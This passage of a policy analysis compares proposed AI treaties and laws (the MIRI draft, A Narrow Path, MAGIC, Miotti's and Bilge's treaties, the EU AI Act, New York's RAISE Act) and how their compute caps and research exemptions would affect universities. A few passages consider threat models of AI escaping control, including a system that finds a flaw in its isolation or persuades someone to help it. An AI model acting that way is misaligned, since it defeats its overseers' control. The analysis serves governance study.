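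The treaty would have little effect on a university below the threshold, except that cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use. A university above the threshold would get no special treatment. The treaty would ideally cover both public and private developers, and Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt even an international research institute.

The treaty's main weakness is that it relies on tests, which cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill probably lacks the skill, while one that passes may still be harmless in practice. Weak models should therefore be fairly easy to clear, which would help many academic projects. For strong models, the treaty would require institutes to be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but would require a pause only if they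 find it unacceptable. It does not specify what happens when an institute can establish neither.

### Where the lines fall

Most of the figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Those for the 2023 proposals by Miotti and Akash Wasil come from Scholefield and colleagues, who take them from two companion papers. Dividing a speed limit by 990 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of one H100, gives the equivalent number of H100s.

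| Proposal | Training regulated from | Training banned above | Clusters regulated from | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, except in one joint laboratory | none listed | none listed |
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none listed | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | none listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
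| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | left to safety institutes | no fixed cap | none | none |

Aguirre's speed cap limits how fast anyone may run a finished model. A university would need about 100,000 H100s running one model to reach that limit, so the cap would hardly affect universities.

The thresholds for regulated clusters matter much more. Two servers with eight H100s each need no registration under the MIRI draft and no licence under *A Narrow Path*. A 64-chip cluster is subject to inspection under the MIRI draft but is below the thresholds in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a real "small university cluster" with a power capacity of 0.5 megawatts, enough for about 500 H100-equivalents by their rule of thumb of one kilowatt each. If the university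 filled it with modern AI chips, the cluster would need a licence under *A Narrow Path* but would still be at half of Aguirre's threshold.

A high cap on training does not protect every large scientific machine if there is also a speed cap. A machine that many universities share could easily exceed 1,000 H100s, and its operator would then need remote permission under Aguirre's proposal. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit a national research supercomputer with more than 10,000 H100s, whatever its scientists used it for.

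These conversions depend on how a treaty counts operations. Aguirre notes that about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth some $5 million in early 2025, could also reach 10^18 FLOP/s when running a model. Newer chips gain much of their speed from coarser number formats, and the same purchase would count for much less if measured in the 16-bit operations that define an H100-equivalent. A university could be above or below Aguirre's threshold depending on which format the technical standard used.

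The hospital that wants to spend 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a medical model would need a carve-out under the MIRI draft, but neither *A Narrow Path* nor Aguirre would require a licence if it used 64 H100s, because both the run and the cluster would be small enough. The run would take about a year. With 500 H100s it would take about 47 days, and the hospital would need a cluster licence under *A Narrow Path* but still no permission from Aguirre's governor.

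*A Narrow Path* leaves a wide margin between its two kinds of limit. A cluster just below its licensing threshold, running continuously, would need just over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, just below Aguirre's threshold, would reach that total in less than four months. Aguirre is therefore more generous to large university machines, but he relies more on their owners to report big training runs honestly.

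### A government exception for 1,700 chips

No government has adopted any of these proposals. The nearest official rule is the Low Processing Performance exception in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Buyers based in 18 allied countries and territories could mostly avoid the licence by certifying that they met the rule's conditions. The Low Processing Performance exception covered small orders from most other places.

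The exception allowed each recipient 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" per calendar year. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit was roughly 1,700 H100s. A university in Brazil or Kenya could have bought that many each year without a licence. Recipients located or headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo could not use the exception.

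Most of the conditions were certification and reporting requirements. Before shipment, the recipient had to certify that the order would not take it over the annual limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the Bureau within 30 days of the export. Exporters also had to report shipments that added up to more than 3.2 million units, or about 200 H100s. Recipients had to notify the Bureau when they reached the full amount. Exporters had to sell directly to the owner, not through a distributor.

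The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that such quantities did "not present significant national security risks". Under the assumptions used for the MIRI draft, however, the owner of 1,700 H100s could exceed that draft's cap in a week and reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks. The comparison is limited because the Bureau wanted to keep the most advanced AI away from rival states and preserve American leadership, not to prevent superintelligence. Still, the exception shows that officials worried about dangerous AI were willing to let an ordinary buyer have a hundred times as many chips as the MIRI draft leaves unregistered.

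Nobody found out how well the exception worked. Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### The price of a high cap

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote in March 2025. The largest runs later that year used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap, so it would have allowed all of them and left room for runs twice as large. If MIRI is right that the frontier models of 2025 were close to dangerous abilities, this cap is too high to prevent the next models.

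Aguirre replies that the international agency could lower the cap as methods improve. His proposal needs this power because, according to evidence he cites from image recognition, the computation required for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in five years, and its developer would not even have to report its size. Aguirre admits that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a computation limit would not stay useful for very long, but he argues that it would still gain valuable time.

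But lowering the limits would gradually remove what makes this position attractive to scientists. If regulators cut the 100-chip line in *A Narrow Path* by the same factor of 2.5 each year, it would fall to 40 chips after one year and to 16, the MIRI draft's figure, after two. Aguirre's line of 1,000 would reach 16 in about four and a half years. If algorithmic progress continues at that pace, a high cap would spare university clusters for only a few years, unless regulators decided to tolerate more capable models.

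Aguirre has a better answer to MIRI's other objection, that a licensing authority would not know what to look for. Before deploying a system strong in all three respects, a developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below a set level, giving a numerical estimate and justifying it. Regulators would refuse permission even if no developer could do this, so the companies building the strongest systems would bear the consequences of not knowing the risk. Most university models would be too weak or too narrow to need a guarantee. The rule would be close to a ban on the strongest systems, though, and regulators would have to be willing to keep refusing some of the richest companies in the world.

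### Regulators who answer to governments

*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators with adequate independence from politics. Critics doubt that China could provide one, because its regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020 Chinese authorities stopped the share offering of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. A regulator that acts on political signals could also ignore a favoured AI company's oversized training run.

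Local officials could also be an obstacle, since their careers depend partly on growth and investment. During China's clean-air campaign from 2013 to 2017, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed when the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials might similarly protect an AI company or a university computing centre that brought their province prestige.

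These examples make a strong case against relying on a national licence alone, but they do not show that outside checks would fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies that are not independent of the party. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave enforcement to governments, but Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. China had no official AI safety institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

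In the United States, the problem is instead that rules may not last. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs, and the AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months. Aguirre's plan would begin with an American executive order or agency action, so a new president could cancel the first stage before an international agreement replaced it.

To depend less on weak national regulators, Aguirre would have chips report their use directly to the international agency, as well as to their owner, in the final stage of his plan. Al Ramiah and colleagues would publish the designs of the security hardware so that rival governments could check them. Their proposal could also require several parties to agree before anyone unlocked a model. Universities might also find automatic reports less trouble than visits from inspectors.

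The hardware that could best resist tampering by a determined government does not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect its development to take several years of research, and they warn that well-resourced actors might tamper with the software version that manufacturers could supply sooner. A national government might be able to do this, although a university is unlikely to.

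## One international research facility, or no exceptions at all

A treaty would depend less on national regulators if no company or government could train large models. Several drafters would ban such training everywhere except in one institution that many states run jointly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes such an institution in some detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that equals humans at a wide range of intellectual tasks.

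MAGIC would be the only body legally allowed to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which is also the cap in the MIRI draft. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that audits of finished models come too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. Overseers would have to watch the whole run and be able to stop it, which is easier in a building they control.

A monopoly would also remove competitive pressure. Safer designs will probably be slower to build and less capable, at least at first, and a company that chooses them loses customers to one that doesn't. MAGIC would have no rivals, so it could take as long as it needed.

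Outside the facility, cloud companies would block training runs above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring within a country, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That is too optimistic for universities, many of which train on their own chips. The plan does include a directory of chips and export controls at a later stage. It also suggests a lower threshold, above which national authorities would require reports and audits, but gives no figure, so a university can't tell how much of its ordinary work would require them.

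### Working inside MAGIC

Scientists from any member state could apply to work at MAGIC. Selectors would consider expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and the balance of nationalities. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that openness conflicts with security. To resolve this, they would have as many states as possible join the ban and far fewer take part in the most advanced research. A small country might therefore give up large-scale training without having any of its scientists at MAGIC.

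Conditions at MAGIC would resemble those of a weapons laboratory. The computers would have no connection to the internet, guards would patrol the site, and each group would know only its own part of the work. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison, and academics might leave with nothing to publish. Departing scientists could not join similar AI projects elsewhere.

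Supporters often call such a facility a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. As at CERN, members would share the cost and the machine. But CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results generally available, and visiting physicists take their data back to their own universities, whereas MAGIC would have to vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member states.

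Hausenloy and colleagues leave the consortium's governance largely open. They expect the United States, China or both to champion it with an initial coalition, and they want early, credible promises that every other country can take part. They suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They do not propose a council or a voting rule, which is a serious gap in a plan for a worldwide monopoly.

Members would share the benefits equitably. MAGIC would start with narrow scientific systems, such as extensions of AlphaFold or tools for cancer research, and would release results after checking that they were safe. Copying a scientific finding costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. The consortium would move on to general-purpose systems later, if it judged them safe enough, and members would then divide the economic gains.

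The hospital that wants to use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a medical model could not do so on its own chips. Hausenloy and colleagues expect narrow systems in fields such as medical imaging to continue unaffected, but their cap limits the number of operations regardless of a model's purpose. If MAGIC took on the project, the hospital might have to send its patient records to Singapore. Some versions of the plan include a "compute bank", through which outside researchers could use monitored chips remotely. This would suit a university better, although Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify whether users of the bank could exceed the cap.

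MAGIC's own research would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, the strongest available in 2023. Its scientists would try to match those abilities with designs that people can understand and that have provable limits. They would build something more capable only after that succeeded. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for new discoveries.

Hausenloy and colleagues themselves raise two problems with this programme. Central control could slow safety research, because many independent groups would probably try more ideas. As a compromise, Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although this would be somewhat less secure. Safety research could also be dangerous. If MAGIC learned to get the same ability from a smaller model, someone could apply the method to the largest existing models and make them much stronger.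 MAGIC might therefore have to withhold some of its best work from the universities that could build on it.

### A laboratory that is also a regulator

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gives the consortium many more duties. Miotti first published this policy paper with Akash Wasil for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. MAGIC would set and revise the thresholds, certify national regulators, and maintain a "kill switch" that governments could use to quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Governments would hold regular drills, and one suggested drill is taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

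The laboratory would house security-cleared scientists from all member states on a closed site with an isolated network. It could build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely.

Below the cap, a developer in the monitored band would have to show a certified regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Miotti borrows this burden of proof from nuclear safety, where a plant's builder must show that the risk is below a fixed level. Nuclear engineers know how to estimate the chance of an accident, but Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to provide comparable evidence. If regulators applied the standard strictly, almost no one could work in the monitored band, not even a university with an obviously weak model. If they applied it leniently, they could approve weak models, but the rule would then depend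 on their judgement.

The draft *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* (2023), by Tolga Bilge, proposes a similar laboratory with a different compute range. Scholefield and colleagues report that only this Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and that even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would study AI safety, including how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The treaty would also set up an international commission.

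The lower limit would be hard on universities, because a 64-chip cluster can reach 10^23 FLOP in 18 days. Bilge would reserve runs of that size for an international laboratory, although one department could complete them during a summer break. But the upper limit would also apply to the laboratory, whereas neither version of MAGIC has a fixed ceiling.

In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a third arrangement, which Scholefield and colleagues also describe. It has the same two steps but defines them by risk. A joint laboratory would develop models whose risk exceeds a "tolerable" level, and models with an "unacceptable" risk would be prohibited until adequate safety and control methods exist. This would exempt a large but harmless medical model, if someone could measure its risk before training.

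An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for a joint safety laboratory and a compliance commission alongside training thresholds. It also proposes sharing results by giving people online access to models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits. A university could then use a strong model without holding a copy, but its researchers could study the model's inner workings only as far as the operator allowed.

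### Miotti's treaty and the missing consortium

The treaty text that accompanies the policy paper is stricter than the paper. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts regulation at 10^21 FLOP and sets the ban at 10^24. On the assumptions used for the MIRI draft, a single server with eight H100s would reach the lower threshold in about 35 hours. A university would therefore need to meet security, risk assessment or audit requirements for runs that the MIRI draft leaves unrestricted. Article II of Miotti's treaty also prohibits human-level AI at any size.

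Miotti's treaty would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap, for both civilian and military purposes. As worded, it would require a university that had downloaded DeepSeek's V3 model, which is over the cap, to delete it, whereas MIRI's draft would let everyone keep existing models. For researchers who study published models, a ban on possession could be worse than any limit on training. The rules for the monitored band also apply to anyone who uses a model, so a sociology department that runs a modest published model on its own server might have to prove that it has proper safeguards.

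The treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading very little of that work would count towards the cap, the treaty's main limit. Negotiators could easily fix this with a conversion rule.

Under Article V, each government would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware. The treaty doesn't define "large", so a university could not tell whether it would take eight chips or eight hundred to be included. The reports must make it possible to check declared facilities and detect secret ones. But Article V leaves the terms for independent evaluators to later negotiations, and until those succeeded, the other members would have to rely on each government's own reports.

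Article VI commits members to negotiate the creation of an international agency. The agency would verify compliance and research "highly powerful" AI systems to learn how to control them. It could also adjust both thresholds, and lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

The policy paper exempts MAGIC from the ban, but the treaty's articles neither exempt the consortium nor mention it. Miotti endorses the idea in the treaty's introduction, so the omission probably reflects a plan to work out the institution's details later. But every member promises to prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP, and the agency would have to work on some member's territory. The treaty as written would therefore stop it from training a model above that threshold or keeping a copy of an existing one. Its scientists would have to learn how to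 control powerful systems by studying weak ones, unless the agency first raised the threshold for everybody.

Article VI also puts one organisation in charge of doing the research, judging the evidence and lifting the ban. Researchers who have spent years on a design are poor judges of whether it is ready. The yearly conference of member states, which also reviews the cap, would provide some check on them. A separate body of assessors with no stake in the laboratory's success would provide a better check.

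### Pooled computing in 2025 and 2026

Later proposals for shared facilities mostly give up the idea of a single laboratory for the whole world. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI, alongside an international agency and an agreement on the supply of secure chips. The partnership would be easier to start than MAGIC because the United States and China would not have to share a laboratory. But it would leave out Chinese scientists and could give China more reason to build a rival.

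The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European facility. Its member countries would keep ultimate control, with advice from two independent expert boards. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Tiers of membership would let more countries join without seeing sensitive technology. These terms are more specific than anything in the MAGIC paper, and the facility could operate under existing EU law. It could give European academics access to large computers, but it would do nothing to stop dangerous training elsewhere.

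The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, returns to a global monopoly. A new international organisation would gather most frontier chips into one or a few secure sites and supervise all research above a size threshold. The threshold would fall as better methods made smaller runs dangerous, so more research would have to move to the supervised sites. Member states could use the resulting models for approved purposes, and the organisation would monitor what the models did. Over time, states would regain control of more chips for running these models, perhaps under quotas based on population and need.

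The strategy addresses the danger that the monopoly itself might abuse its power, which the MAGIC paper barely discusses. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off the chips against the organisation's wishes. The sites would be far from cities so that, as a last resort, a state could destroy them with missiles without killing many people. This would be a strong check on a rogue institution, but it requires states to keep the means and the will to bomb a laboratory where their own scientists work. Governments might also disagree about when to strike, and a mistaken strike could start a war.

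### If nobody knows how, it does not matter who

The case against exempting any facility starts from the same premise as the MIRI draft, that nobody can reliably give a very capable AI the goals people intend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, concludes that humanity should not build systems that could cause extinction until it has justified confidence in a good outcome. Scher and colleagues would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, possibly for decades.

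An international laboratory, like a company, would not know how to make a system's goals safe. Its guards could keep thieves out, but a system much more intelligent than its keepers might find a flaw in the isolation or persuade someone to help it. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, makes the general point that if a rogue AGI truly threatens humanity, it does not matter which state or laboratory creates it first. Scher similarly argues that superintelligence built anywhere on Earth would threaten people everywhere.

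An exemption could also undermine the ban politically. Governments can justify a ban with no exceptions, even for national security or curing cancer, by explaining that the banned work might kill everyone. The ban is harder to justify if a chosen group may do that work anyway. Countries with no scientists in the facility would ask why they should trust it, and those with urgent projects would ask for exemptions of their own.

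One critic argues that the MAGIC exemption can't be both safe and easy to defend, wherever the cap is set. If the cap is so low that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for projects they consider vital. If it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, the consortium should not cross it either.

The argument against exempting a single international laboratory is strongest if the laboratory intends to build superintelligence, and weaker if it wants to go only slightly past the cap. Because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, a cautious treaty would set the cap well below the likely danger, and many runs just above it would carry a small risk. If each run carried an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, a hundred companies making one run each would face a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1 percent for a single laboratory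 making one run. The exemption could then be reasonable even if the laboratory was no more skilled than the companies. But no sensible treaty would permit even one run with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

The first half of the dilemma still applies in this range. The hospital's model, for example, could be quite safe and yet illegal, and a health ministry would press for permission. A joint facility could relieve that pressure if it accepted outside projects promptly and treated countries fairly. MAGIC's plan for a small, secretive staff makes this difficult.

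The claim that it does not matter who builds the system also applies only to loss of control. Miotti's treaty names human misuse as a separate danger, and for misuse the builder matters a great deal, because a secured laboratory with vetted staff is less likely than a careless company to let a terrorist group obtain a model that can help design a biological weapon. Someone who worries mainly about misuse has good reason to prefer MAGIC to a commercial race.

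### Whether safety research needs larger models

Supporters of an exempt facility reply that a complete ban could last for ever. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in large models, researchers who study small ones might never learn how to prevent it. Hausenloy and colleagues note that current models often show unexpected abilities, some of which are discovered only after millions of people have used the models. On this view, the world needs at least one place where scientists can examine such systems under close supervision.

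This is a good reason to let researchers keep and study existing large models, but a weaker reason to let them train bigger ones. A laboratory could test whether its safety methods work on today's strongest models, as MAGIC would at the start, and leave the cap in place until they do. Miotti's treaty prohibits possession, which would block even this, so it needs a research exemption much more than the MIRI draft does.

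At some point, researchers might report that they can learn nothing more from existing models. The "no exceptions" camp would then have to choose between an indefinite halt and a risky experiment. It favors waiting, because the world could recover from decades of delay but not from extinction. That position is consistent, but it assumes the ban can hold for decades while methods improve outside it. Even MIRI's drafters, who share the camp's premise, allow exceptions above the cap for safety evaluations.

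### Whether one site is easier to watch

Inspectors can learn the normal routine of a single building, follow every large run and cut the power if something goes wrong. Monitoring a thousand companies this way would take a thousand teams of inspectors. A single site also makes it easier to keep finished models from leaving, because the staff can control every cable and door.

A treaty that exempts one research facility would be easier to supervise than one that licenses an industry, but harder than a complete ban. It must still prevent large training runs everywhere else, so inspectors would need the same chip register and the same searches for hidden clusters as under a complete ban, and they would also have to monitor the facility permanently.

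It would also gather the most valuable models and the people who understand them in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, passed its design to the Soviet Union in 1945. A consortium would deliberately employ citizens of rival states, and those states' intelligence services would have strong reasons to recruit them.

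Bilge's ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would limit the damage from a theft or failed experiment, because the laboratory could never build a model beyond a known size. Other governments could also check compliance by counting the laboratory's chips and timing its runs. MAGIC would let the scientists continue for as long as they can show that their systems are safe, which would require outsiders to judge evidence that they might not have clearance to see.

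## Exempting research by purpose, and the case against limits on science

The proposals so far all start from the size of a training run or a cluster. The AI laws that governments have signed or passed instead exempt research based on its purpose, who does it and whether anyone outside the laboratory can use the result.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the first binding international treaty on AI. It obliges governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Article 3(3) of the convention exempts "research and development activities regarding artificial intelligence systems not yet made available for use", except for tests that could harm the rights or democratic institutions that the convention protects. The exemption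 does not limit the number of computing operations or chips that research may use.

The hospital that needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP for its medical model could therefore train it without any duty under the convention. Its duties would begin once doctors could use the model, or earlier if the hospital tested it on patients in a way that might affect their rights.

In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that exempt research should still follow human rights law, domestic law and the ethical standards of science. Once a system from such research is available for use, it should "in principle" comply with the convention, including in how it was designed and developed. A laboratory that hopes to release a model therefore has a reason to keep good records from the start, although the report is guidance and not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

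Besides exempting research, the convention lets governments exclude activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. A defence ministry could therefore train a model of any size without relying on the research exemption.

The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. According to the Council of Europe, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states, which the EU is not. Even if the four remaining ratifications came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

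When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private actors through its AI Act. The wording of the Act's research exemptions will therefore matter more to most European laboratories than that of the treaty.

### "Sole purpose" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces. Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" of building it and bringing it into use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left both paragraphs unchanged.

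While a model is in development, Article 2(8) is the broader exemption, because it covers commercial work as well as science. Article 2(6) matters once the model is finished and researchers want to keep using it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the word "sole" in Article 2(6) strictly. On that reading, if a company builds a general-purpose model and a chemistry department uses it for experiments, the model is not exempt, because the company did not build it only for science.

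The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run at factory scale. The older law therefore combines purpose with a quantity that an inspector can weigh.

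Applied to AI, this would protect small, contained projects that aim to understand something. Pistillo's examples include interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault. A university group that trains a small language model to learn how it stores facts would clearly qualify. The MIRI draft restricts some research topics at any scale, so under it the same group could not be sure its work was allowed.

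Pistillo doubts that the comparison can go much further. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is pure science on an enormous scale, so a rule that science must be small would be wrong. But without a size limit, research becomes hard to separate from commercial development, because a general method that scientists discover may end up in the next commercial model.

Many researchers release their models with their papers so that others can check the results, as good scientific practice requires. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that this may void the Act's research exemptions and make the researchers legally liable. The Act separately exempts many systems released under open-source licences, but not those it classes as high-risk.

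### New York's exclusion for universities

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exempts particular institutions. Under the rewritten text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York's universities share computing. Governor Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

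The exclusion is broad, but universities have had little need for it so far. The Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Without the exclusion, a university would mainly have to publish a short report when it released such a model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's similar law, SB 53, has no academic exclusion, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

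The exemption's wording would matter more if a treaty copied it. It covers universities "in New York state", so a university in Boston or Nairobi would not qualify even if New Yorkers used its model. It also has no rule ending the exemption when a model is released, so a New York university could train a model of any size, publish it, and argue that publication was part of its academic research.

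A company could then take the model over. The Act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a company that only received a finished one would not be one. It would come under the Act if it trained the model further, because the operations from the original training count towards the total. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate included a clause on people who transfer full intellectual property rights in a model to someone else, but the 2026 text has no equivalent.

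Joint projects are a harder case. Miller, in *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law*, objected to the original bill partly on the grounds that New York should support collaboration between universities and industry. The exclusion protects the university in such a project but not its commercial partner. That seems right if the company will sell the result, but it also means that the professor and the company's engineer could work on the same model under different rules.

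### Who decides, and on what evidence

None of these laws requires a developer to apply for the exemption. The developer decides that the work qualifies and starts it. A regulator or court may disagree later, but by then the training may be over.

| Exemption | What it covers | Who decides first | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, Article 3(3) | research on systems nobody can use yet | the developer, under national law | release, or tests that could interfere with rights |
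| AI Act, Article 2(6) | models made and used only for science | the developer | any second purpose |
| AI Act, Article 2(8) | all development before market or use | the developer | sale, first use, or real-world testing |
| RAISE Act | academic research at New York universities | the university | work that is no longer academic research |

This suits universities well, since a doctoral student doesn't have to wait for an official's approval. Under the carve-outs in the MIRI draft, by contrast, the head of the technical body would have to accept that a project was safe before it exceeded the cap.

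Most evidence of purpose also comes from the developer. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as set out in instructions, sales materials and similar documents. A regulator who doubted those documents could look at who paid for the work, who has access to the model and where its outputs go. A grant from a science agency and a plan to publish would support a claim that the work is research, while a contract giving a company exclusive rights would weaken it.

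In medical testing, the same software run on the same scans could count as either development or real-world testing, depending on its purpose. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* distinguishes a deployment that serves a clinical purpose from one limited to technical checks. If a hospital's engineers installed a model only to see whether it could read the scanner's files, they might still be in the development phase. The hospital would probably have begun real-world testing if a radiologist looked at the model's output before making a diagnosis.

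The same article lists ways a developer might exploit the blurred boundary, such as deploying the system abroad, feeding live data into a supposed simulation or splitting a model across several systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that firms could also restructure commercial work as research or as an open-source project. Neither work shows that a firm has used these tactics. But a company that mainly does research could claim such an exemption without much pretence.

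### Why the drafters want more than this

The best argument for exempting research by purpose is that the law then applies where harm to the public usually begins. A model that stays in a laboratory can't refuse anyone a loan or misread a patient's scan. University scientists also already need an ethics board's approval to test something on people. Regulating at release lets researchers find out what a system does before anyone has to decide whether it should be available.

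This exemption works for the harms that the Council of Europe had in mind, such as discrimination and unlawful surveillance. But Hausenloy and colleagues, who designed the MAGIC laboratory, argue that a system could gain dangerous abilities during training, and the MIRI treaty drafters fear a model that its makers can't control at all. For them, the stage when a system is "not yet made available for use" is the most dangerous. If a thief copied the parameters or the system escaped during that stage, a duty to comply on release would come too late.

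A lawyer might try to stretch the convention's clause on testing to cover a reckless training run, since such a run could cause human extinction, which would interfere with human rights. But the clause refers to "testing or similar activities", and a government that wanted to protect its own laboratory could easily reject that reading.

The drafters have particular reason to worry about AI that does AI research. A company could train a powerful model, keep it in-house and use it to design a stronger successor, while describing all of this as research. Pistillo argues that the EU exemption would usually not cover this, because improving the company's own models is product-oriented and internal use can count as putting a system into service. But Pistillo still treats the question as open, and a ban meant to prevent an irreversible disaster would need a much firmer answer.

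Rival governments would also have to trust each other's statements about the purpose of research. Chinese inspectors who counted the chips in an American university would not learn whether it meant to study proteins or to build a general-purpose agent. If each government certified the purpose of its own laboratories, a dishonest government could exempt restricted work by misstating what it was for.

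A scientific purpose doesn't make a model harmless either. Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released with university partners in 2025, is a research tool, but its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data because of the risk of misuse. A law that exempts research by purpose would not have required them to do this.

These objections rule out purpose as the only test. A treaty could still combine purpose with other tests, as REACH does, and exempt scientific work up to a generous size if the researchers kept the model contained. The hospital could then train its model under lighter conditions than a company building a chatbot of the same size. However, someone would have to check both the purpose and the containment, and no draft has worked out how.

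### Training size as a proxy for danger

Critics of the caps reply that size is no better a guide than purpose. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relation between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Thresholds depend on predicting which abilities appear at which scale, which Hooker thinks people can't do.

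Small models now regularly outperform older and much larger ones. Hooker, for example, compares Falcon 180B, from 2023, with the more capable Llama 3 8B, from 2024, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in computation is narrower, because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10^23. The MIRI draft would therefore prohibit a training run the size of Falcon's but allow one the size of Llama's, with approval, even though Llama is the stronger model.

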